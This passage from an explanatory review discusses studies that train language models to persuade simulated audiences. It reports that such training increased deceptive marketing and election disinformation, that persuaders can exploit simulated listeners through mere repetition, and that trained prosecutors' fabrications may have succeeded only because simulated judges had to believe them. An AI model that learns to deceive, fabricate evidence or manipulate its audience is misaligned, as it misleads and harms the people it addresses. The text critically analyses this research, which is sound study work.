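| Social media, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

El and Zou conclude that competing for an audience makes models less honest. The results for elections and for Qwen's social media posts support this, but Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular. In the sales task, the increases in misleading descriptions were tiny. Llama's rate rose by 0.32 percentage points, or about three more misleading descriptions among the 1,024 test products.

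The study's best-known figures make the link between persuasion and deception look stronger than it is. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different training methods. The model that increased sales by 6.3 per cent had a 5.7 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The abstract's election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

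### From simulated listeners to people

El and Zou also provide the most direct evidence that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to real people. They asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the 55.9 per cent predicted by the simulation. However, participants only chose between two short texts and did not buy anything or have a conversation.

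Evidence from longer exchanges is less encouraging. Facebook's bargaining system, for example, reached far fewer deals with people than with its simulated partner.

Most of the newer studies test transfer by replacing the listener with another model. After Cheng and You's persuader was trained against Llama with PPO, its gain also rose against a Mistral model, from 1.34 to 1.67 points, but only from 0.80 to 0.86 against a Qwen model. Liu and colleagues' persuader won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75 per cent of scenarios and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45 per cent, although it had never trained against either. These results show that the persuaders learned to do more than exploit one model's quirks. But language models learn from similar text and may share weaknesses that people don't have.

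The choice of listener can matter more than the choice of persuader. Cheng and You's untrained 3-billion-parameter model shifted Mistral's position further than DeepSeek-R1 shifted Llama's. The researchers asked 45 people to review 149 conversations. The reviewers generally found the Llama listener's changes of position reasonable, but that doesn't show that the same messages would have changed the reviewers' own positions.

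In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) examined how simulated listeners fail. They compared GPT-5's arguments with a program that only repeated, at every turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. Ordinary language models playing the listener changed their beliefs more in response to the repetition. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments left the listener's belief at 0.03, while repetition raised it to 0.92. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the repeating program came second with one kind of simulated listener and first with another.

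A persuader trained on such listeners could learn to repeat itself. Moore and colleagues built a different listener that stores a network of related beliefs and updates them by fixed rules. With this listener, the repeating program ranked last. An AI judge rated the new listener's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for an ordinary model's. But its average error in predicting particular people's final beliefs was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary model, so there is little evidence yet that it predicts people better.

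Models and people also respond to different kinds of argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses online discussions in which people confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. It reports that language models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. In Moore and colleagues' small human sample, messages that relied more on authority tended to be slightly less persuasive. A persuader trained to persuade a language model might therefore learn to cite experts more often than is useful with people.

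Developers can make simulated listeners more varied. Cheng, Shen and colleagues gave theirs equations from research on human judgement. In one, the listener's odds of guilt after seeing evidence are:

$$\text{new odds}=(\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}\times(\text{old odds})^{\alpha}$$

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. Suppose a judge starts with odds of guilt of 1 to 9 and sees evidence with a strength of 18. If α and β are both 1, as in ordinary probability theory, the judge becomes 67 per cent sure of guilt. If β is 0.5 instead, the judge underreacts to the evidence and becomes only 32 per cent sure.

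Persuaders trained against a mixture of such listeners changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than those trained only against ideal reasoners, even when GPT-5 mini was the listener. Cheng and colleagues also fitted the equation to verdicts from 446 Old Bailey sessions. Stronger models that followed the fitted equation matched real verdicts roughly 5 to 9 per cent better than models given a description of a judge's character. Fitting the equation to the court's own decisions gave it an advantage, and matching a verdict is easier than predicting how a particular message will change someone's mind.

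Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated judges may not respond as people do. Researchers could test this by having people judge the same cases after reading messages the prosecutors wrote before and after training. They could tell some participants that all the evidence is true and leave others free to doubt it. If the trained prosecutor's advantage disappeared in the second group, its fabrications would have worked mainly because the simulated judge had to believe them.
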